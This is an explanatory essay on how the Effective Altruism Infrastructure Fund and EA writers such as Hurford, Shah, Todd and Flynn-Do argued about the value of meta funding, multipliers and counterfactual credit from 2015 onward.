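# How the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund argues for meta funding

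## Meta charity and the early doubts about it, to 2016

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) makes grants to projects meant to strengthen effective altruism (EA), the project and community devoted to using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. It pays for things like student groups, podcasts, fundraising platforms and research into which causes deserve priority. In *Marginal Funding at EAIF*, Harri Besceli (2025), then one of the fund's two managers, counted 34 grants worth $2.4 million for the year up to late November. Three sister funds pay for work on animal welfare, global health and the long-term future. According to Giving What We Can's donor guide, *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, EAIF differs from them in supporting work that could multiply the impact of such efforts. A donor to EAIF is therefore betting that the money will do more good this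 way than if given directly. Someone who cares about AI safety, for example, could pay part of a researcher's salary. Giving the money to EAIF makes sense only if it leads to more research than that, through people who would otherwise have done something else or donors who would have kept their money.

### Some terms

Direct work helps its beneficiaries itself: distributing bednets, or doing AI safety research. Meta work, or infrastructure, raises the money, talent or knowledge available to direct work, as when a charity spends its budget persuading people to pay for bednets. The usual measure of a meta project is a ratio:

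gross multiplier = resources the project is associated with ÷ what the project spent

A fundraising charity that spends $100,000, and whose contacts then give $500,000 for bednets, has a gross multiplier of 5. If they would have given $300,000 without the fundraising, its counterfactual impact is the other $200,000. The net multiplier corrects the ratio for this, and also for how well the money is used, staff time and delay. If the charity used $25,000 worth of staff time that never appeared in its accounts, its net multiplier is at most 200,000 ÷ 125,000 = 1.6, and lower if the money goes to weaker charities or arrives years late.

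The value of the extra resources depends on what a cause lacks. A cause is funding-constrained when lack of money is its main limit. For example, a bednet charity with staff ready to cover another district can use extra money to buy more nets. A cause is talent-constrained when suitable people or projects are scarce, as when a research group has money in the bank but can't find anyone good to hire. Extra money achieves little there, and a recruiter may be more valuable than a fundraiser.

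### The meta trap

Peter Hurford set out the argument for meta work in a 2015 post on the community's online forum. A donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, does a lot of good. But Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and several other fundraisers claimed to move many dollars to the foundation for every dollar they received. If they were right, a donor who wanted more nets should give to the fundraisers instead. Hurford agreed with the logic and gave to meta charities himself, but he warned in the post against following it too far, a danger he called the "meta trap".

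Commenters on the post distinguished two levels of meta work. First-level meta promotes or compares particular ways of doing good, such as raising money for bednets. Second-level meta promotes EA in the abstract, in the hope that the people it attracts will later do something useful. Hurford mainly worried about the second level, and he said in the comments that research into which causes matter most should probably count as direct work for his purposes.

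Much of the problem with meta charity is the number of steps between the spending and any benefit. Hurford described paying someone to find volunteer mentors, who would advise new university groups, which would recruit students, who would graduate and give to the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He counted five steps between this and any benefit, and admitted that he had funded a version of it. Each step adds a way to fail, and people are bad at noticing this because extra detail makes a story more convincing even though it makes the story less probable.

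Suppose a shorter chain has three steps, and each succeeds half the time once the one before it has succeeded. All three succeed with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛, so a dollar put in at the top has to yield more than $8 of direct work when everything goes right to beat a dollar given directly. A promised tenfold return is then worth an expected $1.25 per dollar. With five steps at the same odds, the break-even payoff is $32, and the tenfold promise is worth about 31 cents per dollar. The odds matter as much as the length, because five steps that each succeed nine times in ten need a payoff of only about $1.70.

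This discount applies to forecasts. A multiplier calculated from money the bednet charity has received already reflects the failures, so discounting it would count them twice. Many published multipliers are partly forecasts, because they are based on a step partway down the chain, such as a pledge to donate, and on assumptions about the remaining steps.

Rohin Shah (2016), who saw the longest chains firsthand while helping to coordinate local EA groups, pointed out in *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"* that a chain also amplifies errors. If each of three organisations in a row overstates its effect by half, the total is overstated by a factor of about 3.4. Staff at each organisation also have a metric to increase. An organiser who wants more pledges can get them with free food and social pressure, but those pledgers may quit early. Shah doubted that things were this bad, though he suspected that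 pledges from local groups were worse than average. He also replied to the chain argument that a meta charity helping many organisations at once will rarely see all of them fail. This does lower the chance of achieving nothing, but it doesn't change the average payoff.

Hurford's other example of how meta charity could fail was "Club Club", an imaginary student society whose only activity is recruiting for Club Club. If organisers tell recruits that the best thing they can do is recruit, EA ends up as people helping each other to help each other. Shah was not worried about this, because every chain of meta work he could think of ended in direct work, and an organisation would have to change course drastically to break that. His answer does not rule out a movement whose chains do end in direct work, such as distributing bednets, but which spends most of its money on the earlier steps. Critics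 still make that charge. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis writes that EA's circle of concern "increasingly ends at other effective altruists".

The post listed three more traps:

- Giving to meta charities lets donors put off deciding which cause is best. Hurford thought they should face the question, unless they were funding research on it. A commenter on Shah's post took the opposite view: when nobody knows the best cause, it is wise to build up people and money that can move between causes. Shah accepted this for donors who had thought hard and were still unsure. He worried about those who skipped the thinking, and suspected he had partly done so himself.
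- At some point the sharpening of the axe has to stop and the chopping start, and nobody knows how much time there is. Shah treated this as a consequence of the other traps, since anyone who overrates meta work will do too much of it.
- Good direct work may be the best recruiter. GiveWell had spent little effort on outreach, concentrated on its research, and attracted many donors and a large foundation.

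Hurford did not think EA was in the trap yet. He wanted plans to get more scrutiny the further removed they were from any benefit. He aimed to split his own donations evenly between meta projects and GiveWell's top charities, partly to set an example.

### How much meta work was there?

Ben Todd (2015), in *Why we need more meta*, replied that Hurford had given reasons for caution but hadn't shown that EA did too much meta work. Todd had an interest in the answer, as a founder of the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, but he supported his case with figures. In 2014 donors gave about $40 million on GiveWell's recommendations, while meta organisations spent a couple of million, which he put at under 5% of the movement's resources. Splitting resources evenly between meta and other work would therefore mean ten times as much meta work. Todd guessed that the right share was 10–20%. For second-level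 meta alone, he could name just one full-time organisation, plus some volunteers and a few projects.

A commenter who was collecting budgets first counted $4.2 million for meta organisations and $52 million for direct charities. After some reclassification, the totals were $3.2 million and $62 million, close to Todd's figure. But some of the $62 million came from people with no connection to EA. In the 2014 survey of effective altruists, the same commenter found that 20% of donations went to meta organisations, measured by number of gifts rather than dollars. Hurford told Todd that he had been writing for readers of the forum, whom he thought much keener on meta work than other donors. Hurford and Todd could both be right if committed members strongly favoured meta work but it received only a small share of the money overall.

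Todd also thought the upside was too large to ignore. He wrote that many meta charities had decent evidence of moving more than ten dollars for each dollar spent, and that some, such as GiveWell, had moved more than a thousand. These are gross multipliers. GiveWell's compares its spending of a few million dollars with the billions held by a foundation it had partnered with, and doesn't account for where those billions would have gone without GiveWell. His other argument was that meta work was neglected, since Americans gave $360 billion a year to charity and EA-style meta work got a few million. That shows there was room to grow, but it is weak evidence about what the next dollar would do. Another commenter objected that donors needed to know the effect of the next dollar, whatever the movement's overall allocation.

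### The next dollar, and who gets the credit

Shah took up that question a year later. He thought most meta charities should have more money, but feared that impressive ratios would eventually bring in too much. Giving What We Can claimed a multiplier of 104, or 6 on pessimistic assumptions, and valued the average pledge at $73,000. These averages don't show what an extra dollar would achieve, because a charity that seeks pledges in many ways will usually fund the best methods first and spend extra money on the weakest. Shah said he would not be surprised if the marginal dollar brought in less than one dollar on the pessimistic assumptions, but admitted that he had no data.

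Shah had quoted an average cost of £1,667 for each "significant plan change", meaning a person who changed their career plans because of 80,000 Hours. A commenter from 80,000 Hours replied that the figure for 2016 was more like £300, because the guide and the workshop had improved and fixed costs were spread over far more readers. Extra workshops, the commenter added, produced plan changes at about the same price. Shah conceded the point about economies of scale, and looking back in 2021 he thought increasing returns more likely than diminishing ones. The organisations had the stronger argument here, at least for charities that were still small.

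They handled counterfactuals less well. Giving What We Can asked its pledgers to report how much they would have given otherwise. Shah said that every pledge from the Berkeley student group would have happened as long as some pledge existed, but he guessed that some of those members had credited Giving What We Can anyway. He also questioned its assumption that people drop out at a constant rate. He expected the rate to rise over roughly the first ten years and thought newer pledgers were less committed. Local groups then used the $73,000 figure for their own pledges, which may have been worth less.

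Even if each organisation estimates its counterfactual impact perfectly, a coordination problem remains. In Shah's hypothetical example, Alice hears about EA from a local group, and four other organisations each help her along. Each of the five spends $1,000, and Alice goes on to do an extra $2,000 of good. If she would have dropped out had any one of the five been missing, each can truthfully report a multiplier of 2, although together they spent $5,000 to produce $2,000 of good. A donor who supports only one of them sees a good return, but a fund that supports all five loses $3,000 for each person like Alice.

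A commenter from 80,000 Hours granted that credit can add up to more than 100%, but wanted evidence that this was causing harm. 80,000 Hours also offered a toy case in which impact is undercounted. Amy, Bob and Carla have a 10%, 80% and 90% chance of pledging. An 80,000 Hours workshop adds ten points to each, and Carla pledges. A Giving What We Can talk then adds ten more, and Bob pledges. Carla says, correctly, that the talk would have persuaded her anyway, so 80,000 Hours records no impact, although its workshop added thirty points in all. Shah answered that this result depends on the nudges being small, and that if a local group brings a student to 30% and a workshop takes her the rest of the way, both will probably claim most of her pledge. 80,000 Hours replied that it would count at most 30% of the pledge's value, because it used Giving What We Can's own discount for donations that would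 have happened anyway. Shah thought this discount corrected for something else and only happened to offset the double counting. Settling the matter would have required matching records from several organisations person by person, and nobody in the thread had those records.

Shah's strongest point was that estimates of meta charities' impact left out some of the time people spent. One evaluation of an effort to start local groups put the return at $187 to $1,270 per hour of staff time. Counting about twenty hours for the people who set up each group lowered this to roughly $167 to $890. Shah also doubted how many of the groups had survived, so his own estimate was about $200. One reply was that organisers mostly gave up leisure. A leader of the Berkeley group disagreed, saying that the ten hours a week of organising would otherwise have gone into another class, a paid teaching job or research.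 By 2021 Shah thought the criticism had grown stronger. People trying to increase the supply of AI safety researchers often asked for an hour or two of his time, and he doubted that their estimates included it. He also said the main weakness of his post was that it had not shown that any of the traps happened in practice.

### Which doubts reach all meta work

The fears about long chains, Club Club and indecision hardly apply to a fundraiser that collects only for bednets. Its chain is short, its money goes to the bednet charity every year, and its donors have already chosen a cause. Those fears apply to promoting EA in general, where recruits may do anything or nothing. But the fundraiser still has to guess what its donors would have given otherwise. Its next appeal may also do worse than its last, another fundraiser may claim the same gift, and its volunteers could have used their time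 elsewhere. Research into priorities has a similar problem, although Hurford exempted it, because a finding is worth funding only if it leads someone to do something they would not have done anyway.

Some of these doubts also apply to direct work. Shah thought randomised trials gave bednets an advantage, because a control group shows how many children would have died without the nets. A commenter replied that a trial doesn't show whether someone else would have paid for the nets. A donor to a meta charity is uncertain both whether a pledge would have happened without the charity and whether the charity would have found the money elsewhere. In 2021 Shah said that if he were rewriting the post, he would drop the word "meta" and ask of each piece of work how long its chain was and whether others were working towards the same result.

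## The fund's first case for meta funding, 2017 to 2020

EAIF began in February 2017 as the EA Community fund, one of four funds on the EA Funds platform. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which builds the EA community, set up the platform to pool donations. Donors chose a cause and left the choice of charities to an expert. Nick Beckstead ran the community fund and the far-future fund. He already recommended grants in both areas at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation.

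Kerry Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, pointed to Beckstead's track record. Beckstead had advised a large private donor for several years and managed a pool of donations that gave early support to Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to promise charity a share of what they make from selling their companies. One commenter had asked when the new funds would ever give money to something that Open Philanthropy would not. Vaughan replied that the donor would do fairly well even if that never happened. If a donor's $1,000 goes to a group that Open Philanthropy was going to support anyway, Open Philanthropy can give that group $1,000 less and spend the money on the next best thing on its list. The donation is then worth about as much as Open Philanthropy's last dollar, which Open Philanthropy tentatively rated above a gift to GiveWell's top charities. This reassures a cautious donor,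 provided Open Philanthropy does cut its grant, but it gives no reason to have a separate fund.

Beckstead thought the community needed people more than money. In his 2017 talk *EA Community Building*, he said EA had already raised a lot of money for its favoured causes. He used to think of doing good as something like ordering cars, where the buyer describes the model and pays the manufacturer. He now thought that in fields like AI strategy, a funder struggles even to explain what is wanted, so progress depends on people who already understand the aim and will work on it full-time. As a grantmaker, he lacked time to evaluate new projects but had enough money for the ones he could recommend. He said he would be very skeptical of someone who took a well-paid job in order to give everything to the two funds he ran, which did little to encourage donations to them. He was talking about careers,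 though, and allowed that such a job might still be best for some people.

### Complaints and replies

A questioner at the talk asked how suspicious it was that people working for EA organisations considered those organisations a top cause. Beckstead answered that it was not very suspicious, because people who run organisations generally think that way. When the questioner pointed out that the people checking the argument often worked for EA organisations too, Beckstead suggested that outsiders test the parts most likely to fail. Beckstead was also a trustee of CEA, which had received money from the pool he managed and could receive more from the new fund. Vaughan disclosed this at the launch, which let donors allow for the conflict of interest but did not remove it.

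Another critic objected on the community's forum in 2017 that EA attracted people with talk of experiments and audits, then asked them to trust one man's judgement. CEA staff pointed to the published list of organisations Beckstead had funded, though the list didn't show how those choices had turned out. The critic agreed that the launch post was clear, but thought the marketing dismissed objections that newcomers would have.

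The complaints of 2018 were more concrete. By July, the community fund held almost $600,000 and had made only one grant, of about $83,000, to a Swedish EA group. Henry Stanley, a forum user, complained that the platform kept donations in cash with no schedule for spending them, although EA organisations had said that money was worth 12% less to them if it arrived a year late. Others were angry that promised updates had not appeared. The fund's page advertised support for new organisations, but Beckstead said he lacked the time to vet unsolicited proposals from small new projects and expected to make grants about once a year.

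Beckstead replied that he could make most of the grants he wanted through Open Philanthropy, where much more money was at stake, and that badly vetted projects could do harm. He had just recommended grants that would use up the balance. He agreed that a manager with more time would be better if CEA could find a suitable one. In practice, Beckstead spent very little time on the fund, although Vaughan had presented the managers' day jobs as an advantage because they would know the field without spending much extra time on the funds.

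### What the Meta Fund paid for

By November 2018 a committee was making the grants, and the fund had become the EA Meta Fund. The committee published its reasons, which answered part of the complaint about reporting, although it left its reservations about each grantee out of the reports. In EA Funds' *March 2019* payout report it sorted grants by what they were supposed to multiply. Talent leverage meant getting capable people into important work, information leverage meant research and spreading ideas, and capital leverage meant raising money. The committee kept these labels in EA Funds' *July 2019* report and EA Funds' *November 2019* report. Together the three reports list 23 grants worth $1.3 million:

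| Label | Total in 2019 | Share | Largest recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | $851,000 | 65% | 80,000 Hours ($370,000) |
| Information | $264,000 | 20% | A psychologist at Harvard ($80,000) |
| Capital | $183,000 | 14% | Founders Pledge ($110,000) |

A further $10,000 went to a thesis-advice project with two labels.

The committee considered 80,000 Hours and Founders Pledge among the best meta organisations per dollar. Both were growing and had not yet raised the money they needed, so the managers expected an extra donation to make a real difference. In July, 80,000 Hours was $400,000 short of its fundraising target and could not commit to all the hiring it planned for 2020. The managers also hoped for larger benefits, which they called highly uncertain. 80,000 Hours might relieve shortages of people in technically difficult fields, and Founders Pledge might change how rich people give.

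The fund's managers had a different reason for backing young groups, which received over half the money in July. For most of these grants, they expected to gain more from learning whether the idea worked than from the work itself. Generation Pledge, for example, asks heirs of very rich families to pledge to donate part of their inheritance. The managers had turned it down before, but after it reported expected pledges of over $300 million, they gave it $30,000 to try to turn pledges into donations.

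The worry about self-recommendation remained. CEA still ran the platform, and its own projects received $284,000, more than a fifth of the year's grants. The committee had some safeguards. For example, an incoming member who worked at 80,000 Hours could not propose or approve grants to his employer.

### The $100,000 example

The fund's simplest argument for meta work is on its donor page, where the EA Infrastructure Fund compares two donations of $100,000. Its exact age is unclear. In July 2018 the page relied on a ratio instead: every dollar given to Giving What We Can had moved at least $6 to good causes. The version with the example uses the name EA Infrastructure Fund, which the fund had adopted by June 2021. The argument goes like this:

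1. A donation of $100,000 to an excellent direct charity saves 15 lives.
2. The same amount given to a fundraising charity brings in $1,000,000 more in donations.
3. All of that money goes to the same direct charity.
4. The charity can use the last dollar as well as the first.
5. So the donation to the fundraiser saves 150 lives, ten times as many.

The arithmetic is correct. The managers call the case hypothetical, state the fourth premise openly, and warn that real estimates have large margins of error. The conclusion depends mostly on the second premise, which holds only if the extra donations would not have been made otherwise and the fundraiser's next $100,000 raises as much as its last.

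The fourth premise fits badly with another argument on the same page. The managers write that some excellent organisations are held back more by a lack of talent than by a lack of money, and those won't turn an extra million into ten times the results. The example therefore works much better for something like bednets than for the kind of research Beckstead cared about.

Even if the argument succeeds, it only shows that a donor should support a good fundraiser. To justify giving to the fund, the managers add that the obvious choices, such as GiveWell's running costs, are often fully funded, and that the remaining options are hard to judge from outside. Donors therefore have to trust the managers to judge those options well.

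### From ten to a net figure

During a question session in June 2021, a manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund said that calculations like this often miss the donations that would have come anyway, the donors' share of the credit, and staff time, which the manager thought was often worth far more than private-sector pay. The manager also said that money arriving later should be discounted by 10–15% a year, roughly the return they expected from careful investment.

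Here is the example again with invented but unremarkable corrections, including one for donors who choose weaker charities:

| After allowing for | Multiplier | Lives saved per $100,000 of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 150 |
| Half the money coming anyway | 5 | 75 |
| Recipients 70% as good on average | 3.5 | 53 |
| Staff time doubling the cost | 1.75 | 26 |
| A two-year wait at 12% a year | 1.4 | 21 |

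If half of the money would have come anyway, the fundraiser still saves more lives than the direct donation, 21 compared with 15. If 70% would have come anyway, it saves only about 0.8 times as many as the direct donation.

The table leaves out shared credit. The manager mentioned the Shapley value, a method from game theory that credits each participant with what they add to a joint result, averaged over every order in which the participants could have joined. If a fundraiser and a donor are both necessary for a gift of $100, each gets credit for $50. Halving the final figure would bring it down to 0.7, but this correction seems too large for someone deciding where to give. If the other donor would have spent the money on a holiday, the bednet charity gains all $100, however the two of them divide the credit. Shared credit matters more when several charities spend money to win the same gift,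 as in Shah's example of Alice.

### Flynn-Do's model

Koji Flynn-Do (2022), in *Giving Multipliers*, gave a more systematic version for Founders Pledge, which by then was also evaluating other fundraisers:

net multiplier = gross multiplier × labour factor × quality factor

The gross multiplier here excludes money that donors would have given anyway, so it is stricter than the raw ratio usually called a gross multiplier. In Flynn-Do's example, a charity that spends $10 and causes $100 of new donations has a gross multiplier of 10.

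The labour factor is 1 ÷ (1 + pα), where p is the share of staff who have taken Giving What We Can's pledge, a rough sign that they would otherwise be doing good some other way. α is the value of that alternative, as a multiple of their salary. If seven of ten staff have taken the pledge and α is 2, the factor is 1 ÷ 2.4, or 0.42. Flynn-Do used an α of 2 for every organisation and admitted being very uncertain about it.

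For the quality factor, suppose $30 of the $100 goes to charities with full weight, $50 to charities with half weight and $20 to charities with one-tenth weight. The weighted total is $57, so the factor is 0.57. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 2.4.

Flynn-Do warned that such estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three, so the true figure could be from about 0.8 to 7. Changing only the assumed value of staff time can reverse the conclusion. If α is 10, which is closer to what the EAIF manager seemed to have in mind, the example's net multiplier falls to 0.7.

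Flynn-Do's model also extends Vaughan's point about Open Philanthropy to all impact-minded funders, treating them as if they shared one budget and agreed on which charities were best. They fund the best opportunities first, and the best one still unfunded is the benchmark. Suppose they plan to give $1 million to a charity that saves 20 lives per $100,000, and the best unfunded charity saves 15. If a fundraiser then raises $1 million for the first charity from donors outside the group, the funders move their own million to the second. The fundraiser's work has therefore saved 150 lives, though the outside donors may believe they saved 200. This is why no charity gets a quality weight above 1.

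A fundraiser is therefore worth supporting when its net multiplier is above 1. If its donors give to charities half as good as the bar, it has to raise at least $2 for every dollar of cost. Flynn-Do acknowledged that real funders disagree with one another and that a new donation sometimes attracts others instead of displacing them. The model also assumes that the money would otherwise have done almost no good, so it overstates the value of a fundraiser whose donors already gave to decent charities.

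### Giving What We Can's own figures

Giving What We Can is a real case to compare with the example. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* estimates that the organization produced $16 million for highly effective charities at a cost of $2.3 million, a multiplier of 7. The estimated multiplier was 6 for 2023–2024 and 30 for 2020–2022.

*Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Aidan Whitfield, 2025) measured the value of pledges in two ways. Donations that pledgers made in 2023 and 2024, and would not have made otherwise, came to $19 million. The expected lifetime donations of people who joined in those years came to $22 million after similar corrections. The evaluation averaged the two figures, added other donations made through the website, subtracted the value of what staff could have done elsewhere, and divided the result by spending. It used surveys to learn what people would have given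 anyway, and left out the very largest donors because the surveys showed little or no sign that Giving What We Can had influenced them.

Much of the fall from 30 to 6 reflected real changes, as yearly costs were about 2.5 times higher and new pledges dropped from around 1,200 a year to 700. The rest came from better data and stricter methods. The earlier evaluation had assumed that the average pledger's recorded donations would hold steady, but only about 30% of pledgers were still recording any after five years, and surveys gave little evidence that most of the others were giving without recording it. Shah had suspected this in 2016. Giving What We Can valued the average pledge at $73,000 then and now estimates it at about $15,000.

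A multiplier of 7 is still much better than the 1.4 in the invented run, and it already includes corrections for counterfactuals, quality and delay. Part of the gap is due to bookkeeping, because Giving What We Can subtracts the value of staff time from the benefits, while Flynn-Do adds it to the costs. If a charity raises $3.50 of useful money with $1 of spending and $1 of staff time, the first method gives 2.5 and the second 1.75. Both methods give the same answer on whether a charity breaks even, but the first gives a successful one a higher multiplier.

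The result is also sensitive to assumptions. With all the pessimistic assumptions combined, the 2023–2024 figure was 0.9, though Whitfield considered that combination very unlikely. *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can*, by an outside analyst, modelled the pledges differently and got between 8.3 and 9.2.

All of these are averages, and Whitfield expected an extra dollar to bring in less. Discussing the new results in *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (2026), Whitfield said that costs had grown faster than pledges since 2020–2022, and that a multiplier of 30 probably meant the organisation was passing up good opportunities. It now aims for at least 5, even on its marginal growth activities. A commenter asked why it would stop at 5, since spending more makes sense as long as each extra dollar brings in more than a dollar. Whitfield answered that the estimate counts every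 effective charity equally, so a donor who thinks only half of them are any good should roughly halve the figure.

### Talent and research

Fundraising was the smallest of the Meta Fund's three categories and the only one Flynn-Do's model covers. A fundraiser's costs and results are both in dollars, but 80,000 Hours produces career changes, and someone has to decide what those are worth. If the $170,000 it received in March 2019 led two people to become AI safety researchers, each would have to be worth about $600,000 in donations to match a net multiplier of 7. Whether they are depends on what they would have done instead, how long they stay, and how much better they are than whoever would otherwise have got the job. By July 2019, 80,000 Hours had helped fill eight posts through headhunting, but that count doesn't measure how good the runners-up were.

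A few cases can also determine the whole result. Effective Thesis, the thesis-advice project, had coached 60 students, and the managers expected most of its impact to come from a handful of them. Including or missing one of those few can change the average a lot. Local EA groups were even harder to evaluate, because several organisations usually influence the same member. The managers suspected this was why such groups were short of money. In 2019 they gave $220,000 to a CEA programme that chose which groups to fund, leaving the programme to evaluate them.

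At the example's rate, the $80,000 research grant to the Harvard psychologist would have saved 12 lives if given directly. If his findings moved $1 million from a charity that saves 10 lives per $100,000 to one that saves 15, that would save 50 more lives. The grant would therefore be the better choice if the chance of this happening were above 24%. Nobody could sensibly estimate that chance. The managers relied on his publications, the laboratory's reputation and the influence that a few psychologists have had on public debate.

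Grantees sometimes changed their plans. In March 2019 the fund gave EA Norway $18,000 for a training camp in operations, the administrative work that keeps organisations running, because EA groups had trouble hiring for it. After studying the hiring problem more closely, EA Norway dropped the camp to work on other solutions, which the fund's managers thought was reasonable. Calculating a net multiplier for the grant would require putting a monetary value on learning, before anyone had run the camp, that it was probably not what those groups needed.

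## Ample money and too few strong projects, 2021 to 2022

In early 2021 a new committee took over EAIF: Max Daniel, Buck Shlegeris and Michelle Hutchinson, with Ben Kuhn as a guest manager. Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, acted as chair. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report lists 26 grants worth about $1.2 million, including two that the previous managers had made over the winter. The committee considered 58 applications, not counting those it rejected at a glance. More than half the grants were for $30,000 or less, such as $30,000 for a new YouTube channel and $5,000 for a Czech group to give books to students who did well in science competitions. The largest, $248,300, went to the research organisation Rethink Priorities, mainly for nine interns.

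The EA Infrastructure Fund still had $2.3 million and expected to find $3 million to $6 million of valuable grants that year. Its median guess was that it could use $500,000 more than donors would give by November anyway. That is a small gap for a fund that argues donations do more good there than elsewhere. In June, its managers answered questions on the community's forum and said that strong projects were scarcer than money.

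### What more money would have bought

One questioner asked how much the managers would have granted if the fund had held $5 million, $10 million or $20 million. Shlegeris said he would have granted no more than he did. Hutchinson thought the same, though she might have approved one or two more applications. Daniel couldn't think of a decision that would have changed. He suspected he might even have made fewer grants, because he would have spent the time recruiting managers and developing projects for later rounds. These answers are good evidence about that round's applications but weaker evidence about a permanently richer fund, which might attract people who hadn't bothered to apply.

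Shlegeris explained that good proposals were rare because someone has to think of the project, and someone able to do it has to hear of it, want to do it, and have the other resources it requires. In research, he thought the missing resource was usually a mentor. He could evaluate a four-month research grant in about two hours if the applicant already had a mentor, so five hours a week of evaluation would cover 40 researchers. Supervising them would take far more time. He would gladly have spent ten hours a week managing another three exceptional junior researchers, but he didn't know many.

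The managers' time was scarce too. Vollmer said that some people in direct work could earn over $1,000 an hour elsewhere, so a decision about $100,000 deserved about as much thought as one about 100 hours of senior staff time. Michael Aird, who joined the fund later, estimated that it spent roughly an hour on every $10,000 it granted. At Vollmer's rate, evaluation adds about 10% to the cost of a grant.

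### Who gets the credit

Shlegeris asked his colleagues how to divide the credit for a project the fund pays for. The answer matters to people choosing between direct work and earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate). Vollmer made up numbers for a typical grant: 8% for the donors, 10% for the grantmakers, 7% for the fund's other staff and 75% for the grantee. If the grantmakers had helped to create the project, he would give them 30%, the grantee 50% and the donors still 8%. He gave donors so little because the fund had plenty of money and few promising applications.

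If an $80,000 grant pays one person to run a project for a year, that person gets about nine times as much credit as all the donors together, on Vollmer's numbers. Someone earning to give would have to donate $750,000 a year to match that. This is a strong argument for direct work, but only for people who could run such a project as well as a typical grantee, and the fund had turned down more than half of the applications it considered.

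The split also depends on who counts as the grantee. An employee of Rethink Priorities asked how much of the 75% should go to the interns, and how much to the organisation for choosing and training them. Daniel said his numbers would be similar to Vollmer's, but he would want to spend one to ten hours on the theory before anyone relied on them. As with fundraising, credit is a poor guide to the effect of one more donation, which depends on whether someone else would have paid.

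### A toy model of money and talent

Shlegeris called the fund's room for more money "only slightly real", because he knew funders who were nearly always happy to pay for whatever he recommended. The fund helped him mostly by bringing him applications he wouldn't otherwise have seen and colleagues' opinions of them. Vollmer agreed that EA research as a whole had abundant funding, but thought large donors would be making a mistake if they didn't direct more of it to the fund that year.

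Both were talking mainly about longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made now. Shlegeris guessed that a new donor with $100 billion would increase the total value of longtermist EA by perhaps 20%. He accepted that GiveWell's charities could use enormous sums and that animal welfare could probably use a lot too.

Vollmer offered a toy model:

utility = funding^0.2 × talent^0.6

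Doubling the funding multiplies utility by 2^0.2, so the movement does about 15% more good. Doubling the talent multiplies it by 2^0.6, a gain of about 52%. Doubling both adds about 74%, which less than doubles utility, so the model has diminishing returns overall. The exponents are guesses, and the model assumes that 1% more money always adds about 0.2% to utility and 1% more talent about 0.6%, however much of either there already is.

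The effect of a fixed sum still depends heavily on the starting point. Vollmer expected longtermism to end up with $30–300 billion and used $100 billion for his calculation. In his model, an extra $100 billion has these effects:

| Funding before the gift | Gain in utility |
|---|---|
| $30 billion | 34% |
| $67 billion | 20% |
| $100 billion | 15% |
| $300 billion | 6% |

The model is therefore consistent with Shlegeris's 20%, but also with much larger and smaller figures. Daniel's 80% range for the present value of longtermist money ran from $30 billion to $1 trillion, and he then said the lower end should probably be $5–15 billion.

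The model also gives a dollar value for an additional person. If there are 10,000 equally useful people (an invented figure) and $100 billion, one more person adds as much as another $30 million. With $10 billion, that falls to $3 million. At either value, a meta charity that finds such people for $100,000 each is an excellent investment. But new recruits are rarely as useful as the average person already involved, especially if they need mentors who are in short supply.

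Money and talent are separate in the formula, although money can buy some talent. Ben West, who had recruited for EA organisations, said that higher pay kept attracting more people even above $100,000 a year. If he was right, money should have a larger exponent. West also asked why the fund's grants were so small. Vollmer answered that people who could earn millions often asked for about $80,000, since they would donate most of a higher salary anyway. Raising one salary to $200,000 could cost more than $1 million a year, because colleagues with similar skills would need the same. He doubted that high pay brought in many people with the right attitude.

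Shlegeris's 20% sounded about right to Daniel at first, but he worried that he was only imagining the same kinds of spending on a larger scale. This doubt also applies to Vollmer's model, because its exponents are fixed. A donor with another $100 billion could try things that nobody in EA could otherwise afford. Daniel's examples included buying control of an AI company and spending tens of billions on computing power. He thought most of these were foolish or impossible as stated, but that unlikely projects of this size might account for most of the money's expected value. Shlegeris replied that his 20% already allowed for "crazy new types of spending", and that with business as usual the gain would be much smaller. The dispute matters little for a $30,000 grant or a donor with $1,000.

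### Is it worth promoting effective giving?

The managers disagreed about fundraising. The round included $110,000 for High Impact Athletes, which raises money from professional athletes, and $144,072 for Stefan Schubert to study and write about the psychology of effective giving. But later in the EA Infrastructure Fund session, Shlegeris called such work an almost complete waste of time and money from a longtermist perspective, and probably from others too. He expected most of the new donors to choose relatively bad charities. He would still support a fundraiser with a good multiplier, since extra money was worth something, and he liked High Impact Athletes because athletes might change public attitudes, for example to animal farming.

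Vollmer thought fundraising could be moderately useful for causes focused on the present and mildly useful for longtermism, after accounting for staff time and donations that would have been made anyway. He regretted helping to run a fundraising organisation and wished he had spent the time learning about AI policy.

Daniel thought effective giving could lead people to do more than donate. Some people who start by giving to a good charity later change careers or get others involved, and a multiplier based on donations misses this. If a fundraiser reaches 10,000 people and one in a thousand takes up important work because of it, the multiplier leaves out the work of those ten people. A fundraiser that aims only to raise more money could easily neglect this effect. Daniel expected GiveWell to inspire much more of this than Facebook advertisements for bednets, because its research might impress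 people enough to change how they think.

Testing the idea would require comparing people who had come across a charity with similar people who hadn't, and counting how many in each group did something valuable over the next few years. Nobody in the session offered such figures. Daniel admitted that the indirect effects could even be harmful.

### Where to set the bar

A fund's bar is how promising a grant must be for the fund to make it. Daniel said that where to set the bar was his most important uncertainty in many of the round's decisions. He could imagine a reasonable strategy that approved a few more grants, and another that approved fewer than five.

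Hutchinson often asked whether a grant was better than spending the money on bednets. By that test, a $30,000 grant has to do more good than saving four or five lives, at the rate in the fund's $100,000 example. She leaned towards a fairly low bar, because EA had gained money faster than it had learned to use it and a new committee could learn from trying things. But she was wary of harmful grants, because nobody could cancel a bad project once she had funded it, whereas another funder would probably pick up a very promising one she had rejected.

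Vollmer asked whether a project would leave EA with more resources, including people's time, than it used. The project also had to return more than investing the money would, and he hoped for much more. Shlegeris seldom turned down a grant because of its cost. When he rejected a weak researcher, it was mostly because he thought it unhealthy for EA to pay people to "flail around unsuccessfully".

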